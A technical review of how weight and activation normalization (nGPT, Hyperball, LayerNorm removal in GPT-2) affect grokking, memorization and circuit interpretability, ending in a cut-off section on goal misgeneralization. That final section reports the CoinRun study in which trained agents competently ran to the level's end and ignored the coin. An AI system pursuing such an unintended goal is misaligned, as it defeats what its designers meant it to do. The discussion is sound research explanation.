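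That claim does not fit the result for addition modulo 59, which is commutative and has a circular structure. None of the ten networks learned it, and their best test accuracies averaged 30.0%. A network would score about the same by memorizing the training answers and ignoring the order of the two numbers, because roughly 30% of the test pairs are training pairs in reverse. Truong's group showed that MLPs trained with weight decay can learn the task from this share of the data. But Hampton and colleagues ran no matched baselines for subtraction or modulus 59, so they cannot attribute these failures to the sphere.

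Depth affected the outcome even when the task stayed the same. On addition modulo 113, Hampton and colleagues found that the number of spherical networks that generalized, out of ten, varied erratically with the number of layers:

| Layers | Spherical, no decay | Ordinary, decay 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 16 | 0 | 10 |

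The task's symmetry cannot explain these failures, because it is the same at every depth. Repeated projection might make deep networks hard to train, but the lack of weight decay could also be the cause.

Some spherical networks also lost the rule after learning it. In a separate test with two layers, all 25 spherical networks generalized, but five finished the 50,000 epochs with test accuracy at or below 95% while still answering every training question correctly. Two of the 25 ordinary networks finished below the same threshold. Temporary relapses were more common in the ordinary networks, with 22 runs affected compared with seven on the sphere.

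### Uniform attention

Yildirim also removed the delay on addition without a sphere by fixing the attention weights to be equal for all three input positions. The last position then receives an equal mixture of information from both numbers, which is enough to compute their sum.

All ten LayerNorm networks with uniform attention reached 100% test accuracy. In the run that Yildirim shows in detail, training and test accuracy rose together. The spherical networks also succeeded in all ten runs without weight decay, but in only six with it. This is further evidence that weight decay can interfere with the sphere, at least in Yildirim's set-up.

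These results are weak evidence about speed, because Yildirim reports only the highest accuracy within 20,000 epochs. At a learning rate of 0.0006, LayerNorm networks with learned attention needed only 7,800 epochs. The experiment also used a different setting for how Adam averages past gradients. Hampton and colleagues' timings are stronger evidence. Uniform attention made generalization at least nine times as fast in their network without normalization, but it made almost no difference on the sphere, with a mean of 680 epochs compared with 720.

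Uniform attention doesn't restrict the length of hidden vectors or the size of logits, yet a network that uses it can generalize fairly quickly. Unrestricted vector length is therefore not enough to cause a long delay in generalization.

Uniform attention, unlike the sphere, is directly connected to commutativity. In a network without normalization, it makes 50 + 80 and 80 + 50 produce exactly the same result, so every training pair also teaches the network the reversed pair. Training on 30% of the ordered pairs then covers about 51% of the unordered ones. By Kataria's estimate of how the amount of data affects training time, this would cut the time to about a third. The extra data therefore explains only part of the speed-up in Hampton and colleagues' network.

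The same property would prevent this network from learning S5 or subtraction, because swapping the inputs could never change its answer. Normalizing the vectors before attention would relax this restriction slightly, because each vector combines a number with its position, and normalization can make the number's contribution depend on that position.

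## Language models with weights on a sphere

The attention and MLP weights in Yildirim's spherical network were unconstrained. *nGPT*, Nvidia's design for language models, also fixes the lengths of the vectors that make up those weights. Such models need less training text than ordinary transformers to reach the same loss. There is much less evidence on whether they memorize less.

### How nGPT works

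A weight matrix that acts on a hidden vector takes the dot product of that vector with each of its own weight vectors. In nGPT both have length 1, so each of these dot products is a cosine between −1 and 1. The design has no LayerNorm or RMSNorm. With h for the hidden vector and Norm for dividing a vector by its length, it works as follows:

1. After every training step, the software rescales all embeddings, unembedding rows and weight vectors to length 1.
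2. The attention layer computes an output from h, and Norm rescales this output to a vector h_A of length 1.
3. The hidden vector moves part of the way toward h_A: h ← Norm(h + α(h_A − h)).
4. The MLP updates h in the same way, with its own output and its own α.
5. After the last layer, the logit for each token is the cosine between h and that token's unembedding row, multiplied by a learned scale.

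The network learns a separate α for each coordinate. If every α is 0.2, the update gives 0.8h + 0.2h_A before rescaling. With h = (1, 0) and h_A = (0, 1), this is (0.8, 0.2), which Norm lengthens to (0.97, 0.24), so h turns by 14 degrees. In the trained models, the average α for attention was 0.25 with 24 layers and 0.20 with 36. For the MLPs, the averages were 0.37 and 0.32, respectively.

Unlike Yildirim's network, nGPT discards the length of each layer's output, so doubling a layer's output weights has no effect. Instead, α controls how far the stream moves toward a given output. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes normalization in general as regulating how fast token vectors move over a sphere from layer to layer. It compares several designs, including nGPT, and singles out Peri-LN as particularly effective.

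### Learned scales and growing logits

Like Yildirim's network, nGPT has to scale up its cosines to make confident predictions. Otherwise, with 50,000 possible tokens, a cosine of 1 for the right token and −1 for all the others would give the right token a probability of only 0.015%. nGPT learns a scale for each token's logit. It also learns scales for the queries and keys, so that attention can concentrate on a few positions, and for the values inside the MLP, because the MLP's activation function is almost linear when its inputs are very small.

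According to *nGPT*, these scales seem to compensate for the size information that normalization removes. Most of them are not essential, since fixing the attention and MLP scales and learning a single multiplier for all the logits reduced accuracy only slightly. However, this simplified model could still adjust the overall size of its logits, which Yildirim's fixed multiplier of 10 prevents.

In *Training nGPT*, Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026) tracked the logit scales of an nGPT model with 8 billion parameters over 4 trillion tokens of training. After an initial period, the average scale grew logarithmically, so each doubling of the number of steps added about the same amount. The constraint does not apply to these scales, so the pressure toward larger logits acted through them instead. In an ordinary transformer, the lengths of the unembedding rows affect the logits in the same way.

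This growth doesn't show that the model was memorizing, because a model that predicts text better should also make more confident predictions, which come from larger logits. In the arithmetic networks, by contrast, logits grew on training questions while answers to new questions were still wrong. Telling the two cases apart in a language model would require comparing its confidence with its accuracy on new text.

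The growing scale also increased the gradient in every earlier layer, because the gradient that passes from the logits into the rest of the network is multiplied by the logit scale. Loshchilov and Ginsburg cancel this effect by dividing the scales by their average when computing gradients. This does not change the logits, so it does not limit their growth.

### The 2026 training recipe

In the original experiments, nGPT models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters needed about 4, 10 and 20 times fewer training tokens than an ordinary transformer at context lengths of 1,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Each step took 80% longer at 4,000 tokens and 60% longer at 8,000, so training was about 5.6 and 12.5 times faster at those lengths.

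Loshchilov and Ginsburg later applied nGPT to a larger and more modern architecture that combines attention with Mamba-2 layers, which carry a running summary of the text, and a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many MLPs. The largest model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3.23 billion of them for each token. After a trillion training tokens, its validation loss was 1.175, compared with 1.211 for the same architecture without nGPT's constraints. It reached the ordinary model's final loss with about half the tokens, with an overhead of about 6%.

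These runs used a context length of 8,192 tokens, at which the 2024 experiments had shown a twentyfold saving. The architecture, data and baseline all differed, so it is unclear why the saving fell to twofold. Even twofold may be too high for fresh text. The dataset had only about 500 billion unique tokens, and Loshchilov and Ginsburg note that a repeated token is worth less than a new one. The ordinary model may have needed twice as many tokens partly because many of its later ones were repeats.

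It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from keeping the weights on a sphere. The normalized model also had a different optimizer, a different learning-rate schedule, a cap on how far weight vectors could turn in one step, small random changes to rarely updated weights, and the correction for logit scales. The ordinary model used AdamW with settings recommended by another team at Nvidia. Loshchilov and Ginsburg say a limited computing budget kept them from testing every component separately.

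Loshchilov and Ginsburg tested a few of the changes. Their new optimizer gives larger updates to weights with very small gradients, which reduced the number of tokens nGPT needed by 15–20%. The random changes lowered the loss by at most 0.1%. Loshchilov and Ginsburg infer that most of the improvement comes from the normalized design together with the complete recipe. They do not report training the ordinary model with the new optimizer and schedule, which would be needed to separate the two.

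### Fixing the norm of each weight matrix

A simpler approach keeps the ordinary architecture and changes only the optimizer. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, propose Hyperball, which modifies an existing optimizer such as Adam or Muon. It holds each attention and MLP matrix W at its initial norm R. If u is the update from the underlying optimizer, the new rule is

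W ← R · Norm(W − ηR · Norm(u)),

where Norm now divides a matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Every step has length ηR, so the learning rate η directly controls how far the matrix turns. With η = 0.01, a step perpendicular to W turns it by 0.57 degrees. The constraint is looser than nGPT's because it applies to the matrix as a whole, so one row can grow if others shrink. Hidden vectors, embeddings and gains remain unconstrained.

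*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* proves that weight decay has almost no effect when each training step rescales the weights to a fixed norm. In this setup, the weights W start a step with norm C, and the step adds a small change Δ and then rescales the result to norm C.

1. Split Δ into a part along W and a part perpendicular to it. The part along W is (⟨Δ, W⟩/C²)W, where ⟨Δ, W⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries.
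2. The part along W changes only the length of W, and rescaling undoes this.
3. A perpendicular part of size ε changes the length from C to √(C² + ε²), or about C + ε²/(2C). The correction depends on ε², so for small steps rescaling leaves the perpendicular part almost unchanged.
4. The total change in W is therefore approximately Δ − (⟨Δ, W⟩/C²)W.
5. With weight decay, Δ = −ηG − ηλW, where G is the optimizer's update. The decay term −ηλW lies entirely along W, so it drops out.

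Weight decay still has a small effect. Before rescaling, the new matrix is (1 − ηλ)W − ηG, which points in the same direction as W − (η/(1 − ηλ))G. Decay therefore acts like a slightly higher learning rate. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the rate rises from 0.01 to 0.01001. Because the norm returns to C after every step, the effect cannot build up as it does in an ordinary normalized network.

### Scaling results and the role of step size

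Wen and colleagues tested Hyperball on language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, AdamW would have needed 20–30% more tokens to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10% more to match Muon with weight decay. At 8 billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

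The gains depend on adjusting the learning rate correctly as models grow. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* gives rules for this, called HyperP, which lower the learning rate for deeper models and longer training. The researchers tuned settings on a model with 208 million parameters and scaled up to 3.8 billion. Muon with weight decay would then have needed 1.58 times as much computation to match the fixed-norm optimizer with HyperP. Without HyperP, this ratio fell to 0.70, so the fixed-norm optimizer did worse than Muon with weight decay. At the smallest size, where the researchers tuned both methods directly, their losses were nearly equal, at 2.475 and 2.479.

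These results suggest that fixing the norm helps mainly by controlling how fast the weights turn. Wen and colleagues found evidence for this with ordinary AdamW. They trained one model with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.2, and another with 0.004 and 0.1. Both runs had the same product of learning rate and weight decay, which determines how fast the weights turn at equilibrium. The training losses were nearly identical, even though the query and key matrices they measured had norms about twice as large in the second run. A smaller norm did not in itself improve learning for these matrices.

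Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch*, tested the same idea by changing only the learning rate of ordinary Muon at each step so that its weights turned as fast as under Hyperball. This reproduced part of Hyperball's typical behavior, a loss that falls more slowly at first but ends lower. They also found that removing the radial part of each update had little direct effect on how far the weights turned.

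Yuan and colleagues had shown that the two kinds of optimizer are equivalent in strictly scale-invariant networks. They then extended their method to a model that is not strictly scale-invariant. Muon with Hyperball reached a validation loss of 3.221, compared with 3.238 for ordinary Muon. Ordinary Muon also reached 3.221 when it used a learning-rate schedule derived from the Hyperball run. This second result is weaker evidence about step size, because the method computed its gradients from a copy of the weights rescaled to the fixed norm, which put the copy under the same constraint as the Hyperball model.

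If the benefit comes from step size, it gives little reason to expect less memorization. Fixing the norm also does little to restrict what a model can compute. Wen and colleagues consider a matrix that follows RMSNorm with learned gains g:

output = W(g · RMSNorm(h)).

Multiplying W by a positive constant and dividing g by the same constant leaves the output unchanged. The gains can therefore compensate for any fixed norm of W, so the constrained layer can store the same answers as an unconstrained one. This argument doesn't cover matrices without gains directly before them, such as the output matrix of an MLP. Varma and colleagues' theory doesn't directly apply to constrained matrices, because memorizing and generalizing solutions have the same norm in those matrices and a penalty on that norm can't favor either one.

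HyperP also fixes the norm of the unembedding, but ordinary AdamW trains any gains before it, so the logits can still grow.

### Evidence on memorization

Most of these experiments judge models by their loss. A lower validation loss means that a model predicts new text better, but not that it has stored less of its training text. For example, in *Reason to Rote* (2025), language models trained on reasoning tasks with some wrong labels first learned the general solution, then memorized nearly all the wrong labels, and still ended with near-perfect accuracy on new questions. In Liu and Lu's arithmetic experiments, networks instead fitted wrong labels even faster than correct ones and generalized only later, whether the optimizer was Adam, AdamW or Muon.

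No direct test of memorization in nGPT seems to have been published. The 2024 paper reports validation loss, results on standard language tasks, and performance on sequences longer than those in training. These longer sequences are outside the training distribution, and nGPT handled them without changes to how it encodes positions. But a model could handle longer sequences and still reproduce passages from its training data.

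Loshchilov and Ginsburg's losses offer an indirect clue. The table shows how much lower the loss was with nGPT than with the ordinary model:

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Reduction in training loss | Reduction in validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 2.99% | 3.37% |
| 2 billion | 140 billion | 2.13% | 2.63% |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 2.34% | 2.81% |
| 7 billion | 310 billion | 2.33% | 2.70% |
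| 14 billion | 560 billion | 2.69% | 2.63% |
| 30 billion | 1,000 billion | 3.78% | 2.97% |

nGPT's advantage over the ordinary model was greater on validation text than on training text in the four smaller models, but greater on training text in the largest. The two largest models trained on more tokens than the roughly 500 billion unique ones available, so some of their training text was repeated. The pattern doesn't suggest that nGPT memorizes less, and it is what one would expect if nGPT memorized more of the repeated text than the ordinary model did. However, it may have another cause, because the training and validation text came from different distributions and the two kinds of model had different learning-rate schedules.

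Most direct tests of weight decay have used unconstrained models. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) inserted an artificial secret into the training text of a language model with about 600,000 parameters and measured how strongly the model favored it over other possible secrets. On a small dataset that the model overfitted, weight decay lowered the validation loss but did not change this measure. Weight decay can therefore reduce overfitting on average without removing a particular memorized sequence.

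More recent studies of larger models provide less direct evidence. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that the gap between training and validation loss shrank steadily as weight decay increased. It also cites earlier evidence that decay can make models forget individual benchmark questions they saw in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) examined the Pythia models, which are language models with public training records. Weight decay tended to push these models toward forgetting sequences they had memorized through many repetitions, while repeated exposure seemed to protect against this forgetting. The study did not compare models with different amounts of decay, so it cannot show how much memorized text stronger decay would have removed.

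Experiments with wrong labels show that normalizing activations can either increase or reduce memorization. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026), all four kinds of normalization tested, including LayerNorm, increased the memorization of wrong labels in image networks, whatever the share of wrong labels. But in *To grok or not to grok* (2023), which used modular arithmetic, networks with normalization, especially batch normalization, more often gave the correct answer to training questions with wrong labels. The learned weights of batch normalization weakened the neurons that memorized, but LayerNorm showed no such effect. The two papers' results may differ because modular arithmetic has an exact rule that contradicts the wrong labels, while image classification has no rule as simple.

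Normalization can also speed up training while worsening overfitting. *When Attention Meets Fast Recurrence* (2021) compared language models with and without LayerNorm on text from Wikipedia. In a model with 108 million parameters, LayerNorm lowered the training loss but raised the loss on held-out text, even after careful tuning of dropout, a method of preventing overfitting. With 41 million parameters, LayerNorm slightly improved the held-out loss, but the gap between training and held-out loss still widened.

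Verbatim recall can also depend on training settings that don't restrict what a model can represent. Researchers test recall by giving a model the start of a passage from its training data and measuring how closely its continuation matches the original. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), models with 1 billion parameters reproduced less text when trained with smaller batches and therefore more steps. The difference was greatest for passages that appeared more than 32 times during training. A constraint that changes how fast weights turn could plausibly affect recall too, but these results don't show whether it would increase or decrease recall.

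There is stronger evidence that changing the training objective can prevent recall. The training data for *Apertus* (2025), language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, included passages from Project Gutenberg books, inserted at different frequencies. The models were trained with Goldfish Loss, which leaves selected tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns a whole passage word for word. The models' continuations were no more similar to the original passages than expected without memorization, however often the passages had appeared.

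The same kind of test could settle the question for nGPT. Researchers could insert passages a known number of times into the training data of a normalized model and an ordinary one, then compare how much each reproduces. They would need to compare the models at equal validation loss as well as after equal numbers of tokens. nGPT learns faster, so after the same number of tokens it might recall more simply because it is further along in training.

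## How readable the resulting circuits are

Tests of accuracy and recall don't show how a network produces its answers. Generalization, simplicity and readability are separate properties. A network can answer new questions correctly with a circuit of twenty neurons or two hundred, and even a small circuit can be hard to trace if the architecture violates the assumptions behind the tracing tools.

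### Fourier structure on the sphere

On modular addition, Yildirim's spherical networks generalized up to 22 times as fast as networks with LayerNorm, so they might have found a different solution. To check this, Yildirim combined the MLP's output weights with the unembedding to get each MLP neuron's effect on each logit, then identified the five strongest frequencies. With all other frequencies removed from the logits, test accuracy was 99.98% for LayerNorm and 99.96% for the sphere. Both kinds of network therefore rely on a few frequencies, as the Fourier circuit does.

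Yildirim also measured how closely the MLP's activity follows the pattern that the Fourier circuit requires. For a signal y that varies with the inputs a and b, the measure finds the closest curve of the form

ŷ = A cos(w(a+b)) + B sin(w(a+b))

and computes

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (variance of y − ŷ) / (variance of y).

For example, the signal 2cos(w(a+b)) + cos(w(a−b)) scores 80%, because its first term supplies 2 of its 2.5 units of variance.

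The best frequency explained up to about 54% of the variance with LayerNorm, 29% on the sphere with weight decay, and 63% on the sphere without weight decay. On the sphere with weight decay, several of the main frequencies explained less than 10%. Every network of these three kinds generalized fully, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference.

Yildirim attributes the low figure to weight decay raising the effective learning rate of scale-invariant weights. This explanation could apply to the unembedding rows, but it fits the MLP's output weights less well because their size still matters on the sphere.

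The advantage of the sphere without decay over LayerNorm is less clear than it looks from the figures of 63% and 54%. Yildirim gives two figures for this sphere network, 62.55% for "U" and 48.43% for "V", but doesn't define the labels. They can't be shares of the same variance, because they add up to more than 100%. They probably refer to the two signals that the output weights take from the MLP for each frequency, one for the cosine and one for the sine. If so, LayerNorm's 54% lies between the sphere's results for the two signals.

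Nanda and colleagues introduced this kind of measurement and found much higher values, between 93% and 98% for all ten signals in their main network. That network had no normalization, and its logits came almost entirely from the MLP. In a network that relies more on the attention layer's output, the MLP's signals could follow the pattern less closely even if the final answer follows it well.

A low score also doesn't mean that the unexplained activity affects the answers. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar fit to the logits of small networks trained on addition modulo 31. The Fourier formula explained only 57% of the variance in the standard network, yet the formula alone gave the right answer for every held-out pair.

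The measure also does not reliably distinguish the clock circuit from the pizza circuit, in which the signal's strength also depends on the difference between a and b. A perfect pizza circuit would score 81%, because the clock formula captures most of its variation. Sager and colleagues therefore also measured how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same difference. They found clock circuits under every learning rule that led to grokking. Yildirim argues that the sphere should favor clock circuits, but the published measurements do not test this.

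### How many neurons a circuit uses

Sager and colleagues also tested whether normalization changes the number of neurons that carry the circuit. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and trained on 60% of the pairs. For each neuron j in the first layer, let aⱼ be the norm of the weights leading from it to the next layer. With n neurons, the participation ratio is

participation = (a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (n · (a₁² + … + aₙ²)).

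The ratio equals 1 if all n neurons have the same outgoing weight norm and 1/n if only one neuron has any outgoing weight. Four neurons with norms 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 2²/(4 · 2) = 0.5, which corresponds to two effective neurons. The table shows averages over five seeds, with normalization after both hidden layers. A neuron counts as nearly unused if its norm is below a tenth of the layer's average.

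| Normalization | Test accuracy | Participation | Nearly unused neurons | Participation weighted by activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 0.61 | 81 | 0.34 |
| Batch normalization | 100% | 0.81 | 42 | 0.74 |
| LayerNorm | 100% | 0.36 | 164 | 0.34 |

Batch normalization spread the circuit over more neurons, both when neurons were measured by the norm of their outgoing weights and when that norm was multiplied by their average activity (last column). LayerNorm's circuit was more concentrated than the one without normalization on the first measure, but not on the second. The second measure allows for neurons with small outgoing weights, which can still matter if their activity is high.

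The concentration was much stronger when LayerNorm followed only the first hidden layer. Participation fell to 0.094, and 231 of the 256 neurons were nearly unused. The circuit used about 26 neurons whether the layer had 64, 256 or 1,024, while networks without normalization used 61, 175 and 305.

Several controls show that this came from LayerNorm's learned gains and not from the normalization itself:

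- RMSNorm, which also has gains, gave the same participation of 0.094.
- Learned gains and offsets without any normalization gave 0.099, again with 231 neurons nearly unused.
- LayerNorm without learned gains gave 0.53 to 0.58, close to the result without normalization.
- Batch normalization without learned gains and offsets gave 0.996, so its gains also concentrate the circuit, but its normalization spreads it out.

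Sager and colleagues confirmed that the small circuits were real by pruning neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal hurt training performance least. Networks with learned gains but no normalization needed 24 neurons to keep 95% test accuracy, compared with 70 for networks without gains.

The gains have this effect because weight decay shrinks them. A neuron's influence depends on both its gain and its outgoing weights, and when either is small, the gradient on the other is too small to do much against decay. When Sager and colleagues weakened the decay on the gains and outgoing weights of neurons with small gradients, participation rose to 0.997 with LayerNorm after both layers. When they equalized the gradients but kept each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay unchanged, participation stayed at 0.34.

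These experiments used Adam with the weight penalty included in the loss, which shrinks neurons with small gradients especially strongly. Modern language models generally use AdamW and often exempt gains from decay, so the effect may be much weaker in them. In a language model with 30 million parameters and LayerNorm, Sager and colleagues found that 24% of the MLP neurons were nearly unused when the penalty was in the loss, but only 0.9% with AdamW. Exempting the gains also mattered. In a small transformer with a wide MLP trained on modular addition, participation was 0.61 when AdamW decayed every parameter and 0.82 when it decayed only the weight matrices.

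A circuit with fewer neurons can be simpler overall while its individual neurons are harder to interpret. Sager and colleagues also trained networks without normalization in which they gave every first-layer neuron a gradient of the same size. This raised the effective number of neurons from 154 to 254 and made each neuron more specialized, with the share of its input weights' Fourier power at a single frequency rising from 67% to 88%. But the network as a whole depended on more frequencies. When only the six strongest were kept, test accuracy was 86% in the standard network and 69% in the one with equalized gradients.

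The size of a circuit can depend on the optimizer and its treatment of weight decay as much as on the task. Circuit size also affects the results of deleting neurons to find out which ones matter, because deleting a single neuron from a widely distributed circuit has little effect.

### Why normalization makes contributions hard to trace

To trace a circuit in a transformer, researchers try to work out how much each attention head or MLP contributed to a particular logit. Without normalization, the direct contributions add up, because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear. With LayerNorm or RMSNorm, the network divides each contribution by a number that depends on all of them.

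Suppose one component adds (3, 0) to the stream and another adds (0, 4). Suppose also that normalization divides the sum by its length, and that the logit is the first coordinate of the result. The sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the logit is 0.6. Without the second component, the length would be 3 and the logit would be 1. The second component adds nothing to the first coordinate, so it lowers the logit by 0.4 only by making the vector longer.

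Researchers often avoid this problem by freezing the divisor at its original value, here 5, and treating normalization as a linear operation. Another approach uses the gradient, multiplying each contribution by the rate at which the logit changes with it. The three methods give different answers:

| Component | Actual effect of its presence | With the divisor frozen | From the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
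| (3, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.384 |
| (0, 4) | −0.4 | 0 | −0.384 |

Freezing the divisor makes the contributions add up to the logit but hides the second component's effect. The gradient captures that effect but underestimates the first component's, and its two attributions always cancel in this set-up because the gradient has no radial part.

*RelP* (2025), a method for finding circuits, freezes the normalization divisor when tracing a result backward through the network, to avoid what the paper calls "relevance collapse". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which studies how consistent such circuits are, uses the same approach and also holds the attention pattern constant. Freezing these values makes the calculation manageable, but the method then cannot detect a component that works by changing the divisor.

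Normalization also creates connections throughout the network. Each layer receives a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so anything an earlier component adds can change the input to almost every later component. A diagram showing all these connections would be very dense, even if most of them matter little.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

One alternative is to train a model with LayerNorm and then remove it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues did this for all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). Subtracting the mean and applying the gains and offsets are linear operations that can be merged into the neighboring weights. Only the division by the standard deviation is nonlinear, so they replaced each vector's own standard deviation with a fixed average.

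Replacing every layer at once ruined the model. Baroni and colleagues instead worked through the network gradually:

1. They first fine-tuned the model normally on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.
2. They replaced the LayerNorm before the first MLP and fine-tuned the model until the loss settled, then did the same for each later MLP.
3. They replaced the normalization of the attention inputs, treating the queries and keys separately from the values.
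4. They replaced the final LayerNorm, before the unembedding.

An additional penalty encouraged the vectors at different positions in the text to have similar standard deviations, so that one fixed divisor would suit them all. The whole process took 300 training steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest. To separate the cost of removal from the benefit of extra training, Baroni and colleagues also fine-tuned each model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. These are the losses on held-out OpenWebText:

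| GPT-2 model | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 0.025 |

The drop in performance is small, but longer fine-tuning did not eliminate it. The largest model also failed badly on a few unusual inputs. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, its average loss was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, even though the median losses were nearly the same (1.09 and 1.01). The problem disappeared when the researchers excluded passages with tokens that never appear in OpenWebText, such as certain control characters. A fixed divisor cannot shrink an unusually long vector to the usual length, which may be why a few strange tokens raised the average so much.

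### Which tools improved

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small made direct logit attribution, which estimates how much a component adds directly to a logit, exact. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates for the attention heads with the actual effect of subtracting each head's output from the final vector. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original model, 58% in the fine-tuned model with LayerNorm, and zero in the model without LayerNorm, because the path to the logits is then linear. The method still doesn't measure a head's indirect effects through later layers.

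Attribution patching did not improve. It approximates activation patching, in which an experimenter copies an internal vector from one prompt into the network's run on another and observes how the output changes. Doing this for every component is slow, so attribution patching estimates the change from a single gradient:

estimated change ≈ gradient · (vector from the first prompt − vector from the second).

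Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm caused much of the error because it removes the radial part of the gradient. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to choose the right name to complete a sentence. Removing LayerNorm increased the error by an average of 0.026, much less than the variation between layers. The remaining nonlinear operations, in attention and the MLPs, are probably the main cause of the error.

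Removing LayerNorm also changed the circuits themselves. GPT-2's last MLP contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but affect all the logits about equally. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so these neurons act through LayerNorm. They lengthen the final vector, which makes LayerNorm divide everything else by a larger number and leaves the model less confident, just as the component (0, 4) lowered the logit in the example above. Replacing the activity of any of the three strongest confidence neurons with its average worsened the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but made no difference in the version without LayerNorm.

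That version was also overconfident. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034, although Baroni and colleagues doubt that the loss of the confidence neurons explains the whole increase. Direct logit attribution therefore became exact partly because the model lost a mechanism that the method could not detect.

Removing LayerNorm also changed other internal features. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grew to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55% to 45%. A circuit found in the modified model may therefore not exist in the same form in the original.

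### Checking a circuit with a solver

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, used the same idea to make circuits easier to check automatically. A solver is a program that either proves a statement for every case in a defined set or finds a counterexample. LayerNorm's square roots and divisions make this difficult. Without a final normalization layer, the logit for token t is a linear function of the last hidden vector, u_t · h + b_t. If every coordinate of h changes by at most ε, the lead of the chosen answer y over another answer t shrinks by at most

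ε · (sum of the absolute differences between u_y and u_t).

The answer is safe if its lead over every competitor is larger than this.

Somani compared networks of about 8,000 parameters with and without a simplified normalization, built from linear pieces so that a solver could handle it. With this normalization, the solver could not decide whether the answers were safe for 64 of the 128 inputs in each of two tasks. Without any normalization, it proved that all the answers were safe.

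Somani then removed all 25 LayerNorm layers from a modified model the size of GPT-2 Small, which raised the loss by only 0.0087. The removal itself may have raised the loss by more, because the model also received 5,000 extra training steps, and Somani compared it with the model from before those steps. In Baroni and colleagues' experiments, extra training alone lowered the loss by more than 0.0087.

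Removing normalization did not make the circuits small. One task was to choose the closing quotation mark that matches the opening one, and another was the same for brackets. For quotation marks, Somani obtained a three-connection circuit and verified it on 1,280 prompts, but only after replacing a learned attention pattern with a short program and retraining the weights attached to it. The bracket circuit gave the right answer on every prompt only when it included all 144 attention heads. The tasks differ only in their symbols, so the size of a circuit can depend on details that seem unimportant to a person.

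### Language models on a sphere

No study seems to have traced the circuits of nGPT or a similar spherical language model. The *nGPT* paper argues that giving all vectors the same length makes it easier to collect and compare statistics about the model's parts. It also describes each layer as a step of an optimizer, which explains how the hidden vector moves but not what each layer has learned to compute.

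Tracing contributions could be harder in nGPT than in a Pre-LN transformer, where only the final normalization complicates a component's direct effect on the logits. nGPT rescales the residual stream after every attention and MLP block, or 48 times in a 24-layer model. Each rescaling changes the size of all earlier contributions by an amount that depends on their sum. Confidence neurons could also exist in nGPT, because adding a vector orthogonal to every unembedding row would still reduce the cosines between the stream and those rows after rescaling.

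But the divisors in nGPT may vary less. If every α is 0.2, for example, the vector's length before rescaling always lies between 0.6 and 1. Freezing each divisor might then be a fairly good approximation, though small errors could build up over 48 steps. Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with actual effects, and repeating that comparison on nGPT would show how large the total error is.

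## Whether low-norm solutions have the intended goals

A network can avoid memorizing and still learn the wrong rule. Experiments on modular addition cannot show this, because the held-out pairs test the same rule as the training pairs. In most other tasks, several general rules fit the training data and give different answers only in situations that training never covered. Weight decay and similar limits discourage memorization, but they don't necessarily favor the intended rule over other general ones.

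### Two general rules in CoinRun

The best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it with reinforcement learning, in which a network chooses actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

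This is goal misgeneralization: competent behavior in new situations in pursuit of a goal the designers did not intend. An agent that had memorized its moves would fail differently:

| What the agent learned | Training levels | New levels, coin at the end | New levels, coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moves for each training level | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Run to the end | Succeeds | Succeeds | Usually misses the coin |
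| Go to the coin | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

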